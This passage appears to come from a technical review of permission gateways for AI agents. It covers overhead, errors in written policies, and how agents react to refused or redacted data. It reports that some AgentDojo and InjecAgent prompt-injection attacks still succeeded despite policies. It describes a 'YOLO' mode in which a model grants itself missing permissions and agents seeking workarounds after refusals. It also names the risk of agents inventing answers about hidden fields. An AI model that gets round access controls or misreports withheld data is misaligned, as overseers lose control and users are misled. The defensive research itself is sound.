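That figure leaves out most of a read gateway's work, which also includes rewriting queries, fetching extra pages when it filters rows afterwards, and redacting the results. Millstone and colleagues did not measure OBPE's delay, and they caution that a gateway still adds overhead even when it avoids extra model calls. The nearest figure for redaction comes from Yashwant and colleagues, who measured 13 milliseconds per résumé for a detector that finds names in text. Stripping named fields should take less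 time, but none of these evaluations timed a full response of, say, 100 redacted transactions.

Ji and colleagues found that SEAgent, which tracks the flow of data between calls, increased running time and token use. Much of the increase was fixed, so it was more noticeable on short tasks. MetaPermit generally needs a model to assess each proposed call, which probably takes far longer than evaluating a rule, but Ma and colleagues do not report how long it takes.

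### Mistakes in policies

The AgentCap test includes some examples of errors people make when writing policies. Suresh and Gao ran an automatic checker on a customer-service policy with eight permissions and found that no agent could use `delete_customer`, because one rule required the agent to hold another permission first and a second rule forbade holding both. They found and corrected a similar fault in their banking policy. Errors like these block legitimate work, which is inconvenient but safe.

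With GPT-4o, 5.1% of AgentDojo attacks and 8.6% of InjecAgent attacks still succeeded despite the policies. Some succeeded because the policy left a sensitive argument unprotected or didn't label a field as untrusted. The system's designers wrote these policies with the tool descriptions in front of them, so a busy administrator would probably leave more gaps.

Millstone and colleagues deliberately introduced faults into OBPE's code to see whether their tests would catch them. The tests caught all 23 faults that changed the software's behaviour. This is reassuring about the prototype, but the tests would not detect a policy that permits the wrong ledger, because the software would be enforcing that policy correctly.

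None of these evaluations counted the errors administrators make when writing read policies. A company can get a rough idea of its own errors by having two people independently turn the same written requirements into rules, then running both versions on sample calls. Every difference in the results comes from either a mistake or an ambiguity in the requirements.

### How agents respond to missing data

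The best available evidence on how agents react to withheld access comes from refused calls, not redacted fields. Ma and colleagues reran 70 attack cases that involved refusals and varied what MiniMax-M2.7 was told after each one:

| Message after a refusal | User's task completed | Completed despite a refusal | Refused more than once | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason and guidance | 60.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 0.0% |
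| "Tool call denied" | 52.9% | 32.5% | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| No message | 50.0% | 34.9% | 76.7% | 2.9% |

The middle two columns cover only cases with a refusal. Agents that received a reason finished more tasks and had fewer repeated refusals. The differences are small in absolute terms, such as 42 tasks (60.0%) versus 37 (52.9%), but they support telling an agent about a limit when the explanation reveals nothing sensitive.

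A stripped field may be harder for an agent to handle than a refused call. A failed call gives the agent reason to suspect a restriction, but a transaction returned without its memo looks like an ordinary record. Millstone and colleagues didn't test how often agents mistake such a record for a complete one.

In one example from Sharma and Grossman's browser demonstration, AC4A covered the calendar with a dark box marked with an X, and the agent reported that it couldn't view the schedule. AC4A lets users choose how an agent should respond to a refusal. The agent can ask for access, look for a workaround, or propose a new permission for the user to approve. In a fourth mode, called "YOLO", a language model grants the missing permission automatically, which Sharma and Grossman describe as insecure. They didn't measure how the choice of mode affects results.

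Xia and Park's test of masked text measured how many tasks models completed. A completion rate doesn't show whether an agent explains that a value is hidden, invents an answer, or says the value doesn't exist.

A company could measure this with its own records by giving the accounts agent three versions of the same transaction: one with the memo silently removed, one with the memo replaced by `[REDACTED]`, and one with `memo` in a fixed list of withheld fields. It would ask each time whether the supplier charged a late fee, and count how often the agent wrongly answers that there is no record of one.
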